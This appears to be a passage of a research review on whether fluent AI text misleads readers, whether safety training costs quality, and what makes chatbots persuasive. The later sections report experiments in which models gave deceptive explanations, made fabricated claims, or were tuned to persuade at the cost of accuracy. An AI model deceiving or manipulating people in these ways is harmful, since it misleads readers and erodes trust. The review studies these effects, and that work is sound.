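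By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored public forums, where some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but they found no sign that anyone had written code to do it. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gap between the top two as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already public.

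The same research gave some support to the worry about fluency. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that many participants explained away the mistakes they noticed and still found the stories credible because the stories seemed plausible. In an earlier survey, about 75 per cent of people found samples from the two largest versions of GPT-2 credible, statistically similar to the figure for real New York Times articles. The researchers had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 samples, so this result shows what a person could achieve with GPT-2's help, not how convincing its typical output was.

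OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that further training on extremist writing enabled GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

Nine months without visible misuse is only weak evidence that fluent text is harmless. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring forums could reveal amateurs and makers of spam tools, but was unlikely to reveal states or sophisticated criminal groups. They said GPT-2 still needed a lot of human oversight to produce consistently convincing messages, and they expected the skill required to fall. OpenAI had written in August that the issues with large models would "grow, rather than diminish". Still, the specific misuses it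 feared in February had not appeared on any scale it could see. Withholding the model could only have delayed them, since other groups were already building similar ones.

### Text that nobody answers for

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), gives a different reason to fear fluency. Readers work out what a writer believes and intends, and what knowledge the two of them share, even when they know nothing about the writer. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model has no intentions to discover, so readers supply the meaning themselves. Readers also assume that some person or organisation is accountable for the text, and often none is. This mistake becomes easier to make as the text becomes more coherent.

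Bender and colleagues give extremist recruitment as one example. Researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. A group could cheaply fill its message boards with such text, making potential recruits feel surrounded by like-minded people. Another example is machine translation, where a fluent result can hide a serious error from someone who can't read the original. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Because the post was so short, the case shows the damage a wrong translation can do more than the effect of fluency. Bender and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to notice in longer fluent passages.

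Bender et al. (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it stitches words together by probability without reference to meaning. That view is much harder to defend now that general chat models win translation contests, but their argument about readers doesn't depend on it. Even a model that understands every word can produce text for which nobody takes responsibility, and readers will still assume that somebody does. Bender (2023) repeated the warning in a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, describing language models as "misleadingly fluent".

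If Bender and colleagues are right that fluency is dangerous, removing insults from a model's output leaves most of the hazard in place, because readers can still wrongly trust a polite falsehood. These researchers therefore want tighter limits on applications that convincingly imitate people, and suggest watermarks to make machine text detectable.

### Cheap lies and scarce attention

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think such fears are overblown, at least about misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), they respond to claims that AI will increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation.

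On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already cheap to make and free to read, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they already find as much as they want. A false story also has no effect until someone sees it, and AI doesn't give people more time to read.

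Simon and colleagues also argue that better writing would change little. People who spread false stories could already make them look professional, and may prefer them to look homemade and authentic. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved version. Reliable outlets can use AI too. If people read 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, a tool that makes both kinds twice as appealing leaves that ratio unchanged. Simon and colleagues estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance in favour of misinformation. A much smaller increase could still do harm among the people who read most of the misinformation.

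They also doubt that personalised messages would make much difference. Delivering a message to people costs more than writing it, and language models don't improve the efficiency of the advertising systems that do the delivery. Tailoring political messages to their recipients has had small effects at best, because changing people's minds is difficult.

Simon and colleagues limit their claim. Their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong media. They set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might befriend people on a large scale and then mislead them. They also warn that too much alarm about misinformation could overshadow identity theft, scams and non-consensual pornography. Their argument therefore doesn't show that fluent text is harmless in fraud, where a criminal may need to reach only one victim.

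In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots change people's views in experiments, which he would have doubted five years earlier. He now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that it is harder to get people's attention and to shift views they already hold. Researchers pay participants to talk to the chatbot, but a campaign has to find people willing to do so. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is real but modest, given that AI makes the writing itself almost free.

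The sceptical case now rests mainly on an argument about attention. In 2023 it also relied on doubts that AI could write more persuasively than people, but Simon has largely given up those doubts.

### The alignment tax

The second dispute is about whether making a model safer lowers its quality. Many people call whatever is given up for safety the alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The reading list in the EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* includes a page that Yudkowsky published in February 2017, titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be roughly as capable as a person across most tasks. The title refers to the extra time needed to build such a system safely rather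 than to any loss of ability.

*Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of Christiano's talk, defines the tax as what is lost by insisting on aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what people want. He described a possible tension between having an aligned system and having a competent one. Society could persuade developers to accept the tax, or researchers could reduce it by finding methods that are easier to align.

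LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the term broadly to include developers' time, extra computing and lower performance. In the best case, which it labels "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With language models, people often use the term more narrowly, to mean the ability a model loses when it is trained to be safe.

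The argument that safety must lower a model's quality begins with pretraining. A model's next-token loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of real text. That text includes abuse, lies and scams, so a model that never produces them must have a higher loss. This is certain, but it proves little about quality, because few people mind if a model gets worse at predicting abuse.

The case therefore needs another premise, that harmful and harmless writing depend on the same abilities. A personal glossary's entry, also titled *Alignment Tax*, states that "every goal you add competes for the same parameters". Training towards one goal can overwrite skills that the model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A convincing example of a phishing email is useful to both a criminal and a company training its staff, and a novelist needs a villain who sounds cruel. If the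 same parameters produce all of these, training a model not to write the harmful version may also weaken the useful ones. Those who hold this view expect better methods to reduce the loss of quality, but not to eliminate it.

### Crude and precise methods

The opposing view is that most of this loss of quality comes from crude safety methods. Only a small part of what a model can write is harmful, so a method that removed just that part would hardly change the rest.

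Suppose that 1 per cent of the texts a model writes are harmful. A perfect method sets the probability of those texts to zero and divides the probability of every other text by 0.99, so that the total is still one. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per text. The harmless texts keep the same relative probabilities, so the model's poems and summaries are as good as before.

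Now suppose the method also removes 20 per cent of the harmless texts by mistake. It keeps 0.80 × 0.99, or 79.2 per cent, of everything the model would have written, and the divergence is −ln 0.792, or about 0.23 nats. This is more than 20 times as large, and almost all of the increase comes from the mistakes. The divergence measures how much the writing has changed, not how much worse it is, but the removed texts probably include things that people wanted.

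Bender and colleagues describe a real example of such mistakes. The developers of one widely used training dataset discarded every web page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. The filter removed pornography and some hate speech, but it also removed pages by gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves, and with them many of the texts that describe minorities favourably. Bender and colleagues recommend choosing training text carefully instead of collecting everything and filtering it afterwards.

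Some training might improve both safety and quality. A model that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing someone's birthday produces fewer falsehoods and is more useful. The glossary entry notes that the first models trained to follow instructions did worse on a few academic tests but became far more useful to users. Whether that counts as an alignment tax depends on which ability is measured. LessWrong lists posts on both sides, including Cameron Berg's *The case for a negative alignment tax* and Steven Byrnes's *Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI*.

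The weakness of this view is that it assumes a perfect method, which nobody has. Some messages, like the earlier one about keeping chats secret, are harmful in one context and harmless in another, so a filter that checks only the words will make some errors however carefully developers build it. People who hold this view have to argue that such cases are rare, or that a system can use the context to resolve them.

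### Why the two disputes are independent

Whether fluent text is dangerous depends on how readers and institutions respond to it, but the effect of safety on quality depends on how models store and use what they have learned. People can therefore reasonably hold any combination of answers to the two questions.

Solaiman and colleagues feared that fluent text would make deception easier. They also wrote that reducing misuse to zero appeared "difficult or impossible" without giving up some of the flexibility that makes a language model useful. For people who accept both points, every decision to release a model is a trade-off, and delaying a release may be justified despite its drawbacks.

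Bender and colleagues also fear fluent text, but they blame crude filtering for much of the damage that safety measures do. They fit this combination of views only roughly, because they would limit datasets to what developers can document. That limit would probably mean smaller models, a sacrifice they consider worthwhile.

A novelist might believe that propaganda rarely changes anyone's mind, and also find that safety training has made a model's villains bland. She could, without contradiction, want developers to do much less safety training. A bank might share her doubts about propaganda but still not want its customer service chatbot to insult anyone, and expect a precise filter to prevent this with almost no loss of quality. The commentary by Simon, Altay and Mercier is compatible with both positions, since it doesn't cover how safety training affects a model's prose.

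The two disputes overlap when someone has to choose a safety measure. The bank would consider a method that removes abuse without making the prose less fluent a complete success, but someone who thinks fluency itself misleads readers would consider the main problem unsolved.

### The questions of fact

The costly-signal argument depends on whether polished prose itself makes readers more likely to believe a claim. Testing this requires changing only the prose and keeping the claims the same, because well-written articles may also contain better arguments. Machine text could also persuade for other reasons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, attribute AI's advantage in conversation to how much information it supplies so quickly. If that is the main reason, machine persuasion could be dangerous even if polish contributes little.

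The sides also disagree about whether persuasion in the lab leads to harm outside it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that the experimental effects are large but finds no evidence of them outside the lab. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. He guesses that AI's skill at persuasion, in the broad sense, is somewhere between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. But a successful covert campaign would also leave little public evidence, so researchers have to show that they would have noticed one.

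The second dispute depends partly on whether a model can learn fluency from clean text alone. In theory, next-token prediction doesn't require abusive training text, since a model can learn to match a clean collection just as it can match the whole web. In practice, cleaning may leave too little text or remove whole dialects, and a model that has never seen abuse may be unable to recognise it. If clean text is enough, developers could avoid much of the loss of quality from changing a model after it has learned to write harmful text.

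It is still unclear how much each kind of mitigation lowers quality. Filtering the training text, post-training and steering could each harm a different ability, and a small average loss may hide a large one for a particular group of users. A fair comparison also has to be between methods that reduce harm by the same amount, because a method that leaves the model unchanged would preserve quality without reducing harm. Existing studies rarely allow such a comparison. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found that organisations test safety with different attacks, numbers of attempts and judges. They conclude that the relationship between a model's capability scores and the robustness of its safety "remains under-characterized".

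## Does polished prose make a false statement more believable?

### Ease as a cue to truth

Two decades before language models could write well, psychologists had evidence that a statement seems truer when it is easy to read. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", some true and some false. The statements appeared on a white screen, either in blue or red, which are easy to read, or in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, they judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often than that, whether or not they were true.

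The colour of a sentence has nothing to do with where a city is, so this design separates ease of reading from content almost perfectly. But the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how much the judgements vary). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen easy-to-read statement would be rated higher than a randomly chosen hard-to-read one about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if ease of reading had no effect.

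This result is also about the colour of the text rather than the quality of the prose. Good and clumsy writing are equally legible in black type, so applying the result to language models assumes that well-made sentences produce the same feeling of ease as clear letters, and that this feeling has the same effect on belief.

Psychologists think ease of processing is usually a sensible cue to truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that the two often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out, for example, that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve more belief. The cue fails when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth, because people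 notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause. Language models may be a new source of this misleading ease.

People can also learn to associate ease of reading with falsehood. When Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to do this, the effect of colour contrast on judgements of truth reversed. Readers might therefore learn to distrust polished prose, but they would need to find out which of the polished articles they had read were false, and few readers of online news ever do.

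Other ways of changing how easy a claim feels have had little or no effect on belief. In *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, Souza and Markman added background noise to spoken statements and found no change in how true people thought them. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that listeners believe a statement less when the speaker has a foreign accent. In *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, participants gave reasons for or against a headline, either two, which is easy, or many, which is hard. The number of reasons made almost no difference to the headline's credibility (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). Whether the reasons supported or opposed the headline mattered much more. People who argued for it gave it an average rating of 4.92, compared with 3.65 for those who argued against it.

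### Repetition

There is far more research on repetition, which also makes a statement easier to take in. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later judge the truth of each statement in a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimates the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, so a repeated statement is rated truer than a new one about 60 times in 100. An earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies put the effect between 0.39 and 0.50. Small studies that find no effect often go unpublished, and one review found that 96 per cent of published studies on this effect reported a significant result, so the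 newer estimate includes a correction for missing results. Results varied greatly from study to study.

Repetition can make a statement more believable even to people who know the relevant facts, though it doesn't consistently do so for extremely implausible claims. When Hassan and Barber repeated trivia statements up to 27 times, belief rose with the number of repetitions.

The effect of repetition, 0.37, is not a reliable estimate of what polished prose can do. Many psychologists attribute this effect to ease of processing, but others think that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, so that the statement fits better with what the person remembers. A well-written sentence that someone reads for the first time would not have that advantage. The effect of colour, 0.13, is a closer but still rough comparison. A propagandist could use a language model to restate the same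 false claim in hundreds of articles, but the danger would then come from how easily the model produces text rather than from its polish.

### Telling fluent falsehoods from true text

Zhang and colleagues tested their idea of the Fluency Trap with 81 people. Each person read three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and others were invented but had the same length and tone, with details such as a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each person saw one summary with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel showing how many of its claims were supported by sources.

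Among the texts without a label, the fabrications scored 6.28 on average and the true text 5.78, with a p-value of .43. This means that if there were no real difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 43 per cent of the time. It isn't evidence that readers rate the two equally, though Zhang and colleagues take it as confirmation that readers can't distinguish fluent falsehood from truth. The p-value implies that the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 points in favour of the fabrications to 0.7 points in favour of the truth. Even if readers in general rated true text a full point higher, a study of this size would miss the difference more than half the time.

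Truth also varied with topic in this comparison. Every unlabeled true text was about quantum computing, and every unlabeled fabrication was about silk or matcha. Readers may just have been less sure about quantum computing than about silk or matcha.

A bigger problem is that all the texts were polished. People who don't know Chinese history can't tell from one paragraph that there was no Hua Dynasty, and they might have rated a clumsy version about 6 out of 10 as well. Some comments do suggest that the prose mattered, such as one participant's remark about judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed". But without a clumsy version for comparison, the ratings can't show how much it mattered.

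Readers did better in a larger experiment with claims about recent events. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 749 American adults each rated 20 claims drawn from 240 falsehoods written by GPT-4o and 40 true claims about the same events. Participants who had received no advice ranked a true claim above a false one 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They may have remembered some of the events, or noticed a stronger effort to persuade in the false claims. Either way, the model's fluent writing didn't prevent them from using other clues.

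Spitale and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with an older model, GPT-3. They asked 697 people in five English-speaking countries to judge true and false tweets, some written by people and some by GPT-3. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) reports that participants scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising people's false tweets and 0.89 at recognising GPT-3's. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = .0032), so GPT-3's falsehoods were slightly more deceptive, but readers still recognised most of them. The two sets of tweets also contained different falsehoods, so GPT-3's may have been more plausible as well as better written. Results from other early studies differed in direction, and in one, readers judged fake news by AI less accurate than fake news by people.

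### Rewriting a text and arguing for a claim

Comparing two versions of the same text comes closer to isolating the effect of the prose. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) did this in *Lost Before Translation* with a version of the game of telephone. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to pass on the important parts to another AI. A fresh copy of the model did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. The model then wrote a final version for a human reader.

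About 200 people read two texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, either in the original or after this relay. One original was full of hedges such as "might" and "speculative", and the other presented its claims as certain. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7:

| | Hedged text, original | Hedged text, after relay | Assertive text, original | Assertive text, after relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
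| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trusted | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

The relay raised ratings of credibility, trust and convincingness by 0.5 to 1.2 points. It didn't make readers more willing to use sweeteners, but it made them more willing to share the text, by 1.0 and 0.5 points, and people spread misinformation by sharing it.

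But the relay also changed how assertive the text was. Ghafouri and Ferrara put ten versions of the sweetener text through it, with assertiveness scores from 2.4 to 7.2 out of 10, and all ended up close to 4.4. The relay therefore removed hedges from the cautious text and toned down the boasts in the assertive one, and readers found the new level of confidence more appropriate. The level of confidence was wrong in both originals, so a competent human editor might have made them just as credible. How certain a text sounds is also part of its content, because "may help" and "helps" are different claims.

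The relay had different effects on other kinds of writing. It cut a 195-word news article about library renovations to about 50 words, and readers' accuracy on factual questions fell from 81 to 42 per cent, though their support for the project did not reliably change. Personal posts about changing jobs seemed much less genuine afterwards, with ratings falling from 5.25 to 3.72 for a restrained post and from 6.02 to 4.74 for an emotional one. Smooth, moderate prose may help an impersonal scientific text but harm one that should sound like a particular person.

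A model can also make a falsehood more believable by giving reasons for it. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw AI feedback, which was deceptive about half the time, and could revise their answer. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. In one false headline, Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the organisation was launching a national bus tour, with a stop in Raleigh.

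A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the effect therefore came from a three-word verdict with little or no polish. For trivia, the explanations had no reliable effect beyond the verdict's.

The explanations also contained extra claims, so their effect could come from their content rather than their fluency. Danry and colleagues examined this after collecting the data. For false headlines, they found no detectable relationship between an explanation's reading ease and belief. Explanations were more effective when GPT-4 judged that they seemed to support the verdict logically. For true headlines, explanations that were easier to read lowered belief slightly more, by about 0.1 points for every ten points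 on a 100-point scale of reading ease. Reading ease may therefore matter a little, but apparent logic seems to matter more.

The evidence that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones is weaker. Danry and colleagues measured how far people moved their ratings, and people who already had the right answer could move only a little further towards it. Their answer key is also doubtful in places. In one example from the paper, they mark "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange.

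Goldstein and colleagues (2024) tested longer texts, namely propaganda articles. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3's articles in that study were highly persuasive and nearly as effective as human propaganda on the same topics. That was worrying in a model from 2020, because a propagandist could use it to get similar results with much less work. But it isn't evidence that fluency adds persuasive power, since GPT-3's articles did no better than the human ones.

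### Changing the prose and keeping the claims

In all these experiments with machine text, something other than the prose could explain the result, such as the topic, the level of certainty, the arguments or the choice of falsehood. Few studies have changed the prose alone and then asked people what they believe.

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people introductions to Wikipedia articles and ChatGPT's articles of the same length on the same four subjects, including Canada and malware. Participants found ChatGPT's text clearer and more engaging, but not more competent or trustworthy. This is evidence against a strong effect of polish on belief, but it can't rule out a small one, because Wikipedia is already well written and the two versions contained different facts.

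*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that articles by language models were more complex and harder to read than those by people.

The COVID-19 comparison is a reminder that fluent text can be hard to process, since a long, flawless sentence may still be difficult to read. An experiment that only compares "AI" with "human" text may not test ease of processing at all.

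Noels and colleagues report that when Metzger and colleagues prompted a model to write with hesitations, disclaimers and polite phrases, users trusted it less and found it less persuasive than when it wrote with authority. But readers can also infer from a disclaimer that the writer is unsure, and they may reasonably believe an unsure writer less.

Polishing text with a language model creates the same difficulty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes how models distort the certainty of scientific findings when they paraphrase them. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), human annotators checked whether rewritten claims had kept their meaning. They agreed that changes were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. Researchers therefore can't assume that a polished claim has kept its meaning.

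Two recent study designs come closer to testing this. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compares people's ratings of posts with and without AI changes, on the hypothesis that the altered posts will seem more trustworthy because they are clearer. But trusting a LinkedIn post is different from believing a false statement. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrites scientific papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers, and checks that the scientific content stays the same. It also separately varies how confident the papers sound, which avoids the main fault of the relay experiment. However, its readers are language models acting as peer reviewers.

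### What labels do

Labels that say "AI-generated" offer an indirect test of why polish might make a statement more believable. If readers trust polished prose because they think a competent writer produced it, the label should remove that reason. If they trust it because it feels easy to read, polish could still affect them, because the label doesn't make the text harder to read.

Several experiments have found that AI labels lower trust, even in accurate text. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) showed people Airbnb profiles written by human hosts, and people trusted the hosts less when a label said they had used an AI writing assistant. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI made correct scientific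 information less credible. A label that reduces belief in true and false text alike doesn't help readers tell them apart, and it penalises honest writers who use AI.

Zhang and colleagues also interpret their results as showing that the "Made with AI" banner lowers scores for accurate text, but only fabrications scored lower with it (5.04, against 6.28 without). True text scored higher with the banner (6.70) than without it (5.78). The topics differed here too, since the true texts with a banner were about silk and matcha.

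Other experiments have found no effect from AI labels. Li and Yang (2024) put them on both misinformation and accurate content and found no significant change in how accurate or credible people thought it was. Hedrih (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 points on average and were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most participants believed the label.

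These results may differ because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, while a policy message contains reasons that are the same whoever wrote them. Similarly, Böhm and colleagues found that people who knew an AI had written a piece of advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to follow the advice. This explanation doesn't fit every study, since Teigen and colleagues found that arguments were less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. Still, belief in a competent human author can't explain why the policy messages persuaded people.

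### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could start with about 100 short statements, half true and half false, on subjects that few readers know well. Editors would write a clumsy, a competent and a polished version of each, with the same claims, degree of certainty and approximate length. Annotators who didn't know the study's purpose would compare the versions, and the researchers would discard any statement for which the annotators found a difference in meaning. A separate group would rate how easy each version was to read, to confirm that the editing had worked.

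Each participant would then read a random selection of statements, with no two versions of the same one, and say how much they believed each statement and whether they would share it. Because every statement would appear in all three versions, a difference between topics couldn't be mistaken for an effect of prose.

A test of whether polish makes false statements more believable should include a competently written version, because many propagandists already write well. If readers believed polished text more than clumsy text but no more than competent text, language models would mainly help people who write badly, such as scammers working in a foreign language.

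If polish has the same effect as colour, 0.13 standard deviations, and each participant rates one statement, the study would need about 930 people for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That effect would be only about 0.3 points out of 10 on the scale that Zhang and colleagues used. The study would need fewer people if each person rated 20 statements.

Half the participants would see a label saying that an AI had written the text. If polish raised belief only when the label was absent, readers would be taking polish as a sign of a competent author. If it raised belief just as much with the label, ease of reading would be the more likely explanation, and labels would do little to reduce the effect.

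Polished prose might raise belief in true and false statements by the same amount. Readers would then be no worse at telling them apart, but they would still believe more falsehoods. If a study this large found no effect, that would seriously weaken the argument that polish itself misleads readers. The persuasive power of machine text would then need another explanation, such as the number of claims it makes.

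## What makes a model persuasive in conversation: polish or quantity of claims?

In a conversation, a persuader can answer objections and bring in new facts, so the prose is only part of what might change someone's mind. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI systems), and his colleagues have published two large studies of such conversations. In both, persuasion rose with claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims (such as "Rents rose by 8 per cent last year") a persuader makes in a conversation. However, neither study varied the quality of the prose, and the evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is incomplete.

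### Size, training, prompts and personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

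Conversation made a difference by itself. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. The researchers then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
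| A second model choosing each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model choosing each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, which developers train in different ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. It also outperformed the earlier GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size, by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing.

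The researchers tried two kinds of post-training. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had no detectable effect on persuasion. In the other method, a second model, called a reward model, predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without access to the largest models could therefore still build a fairly persuasive one.

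Personal information made models only slightly more persuasive, despite widespread fears about messages tailored to each voter. The researchers gave models people's initial views and their reasons for them, and in some cases their age, politics and other details. No method of using this information increased persuasion by more than one point.

They also compared eight prompts. The most effective was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on political campaigning did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

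To find out why the factual prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few prompts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. In a separate analysis of all the conditions, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion that the experiments produced, and 75 per cent among the commercial models.

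The number of claims explains little of the reward model's success. In the open models, using it to choose the best reply added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims should have added about 0.35 points, but persuasion rose by 2.3. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, perhaps more relevant claims or better wording. The study doesn't show which.

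### Persuasion and accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 per cent of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Compared with other prompts, the factual prompt lowered the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The reward model lowered accuracy in the open models by only 2 points.

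The researchers used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive. These shifted views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in a typical condition. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent typically. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, but also about three times as many accurate claims.

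False claims may persuade better than true ones, for instance because a model can invent the statistic it needs, or they may be a by-product of making so many claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model eventually runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts to use weaker material. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims persuade better by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The comparison across all the conditions is more informative. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

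A more persuasive model isn't necessarily less accurate. Among the open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, presumably because they had learned more facts and could make more claims before their accuracy fell.

### Elite debaters

If the advantage comes from supplying information quickly, AI should beat even very skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals in a text chat with a person or one of several recent models, and weren't told whether their partner was human. All the models had the factual prompt from the earlier study. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

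The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public and roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament. They also included 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each, and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

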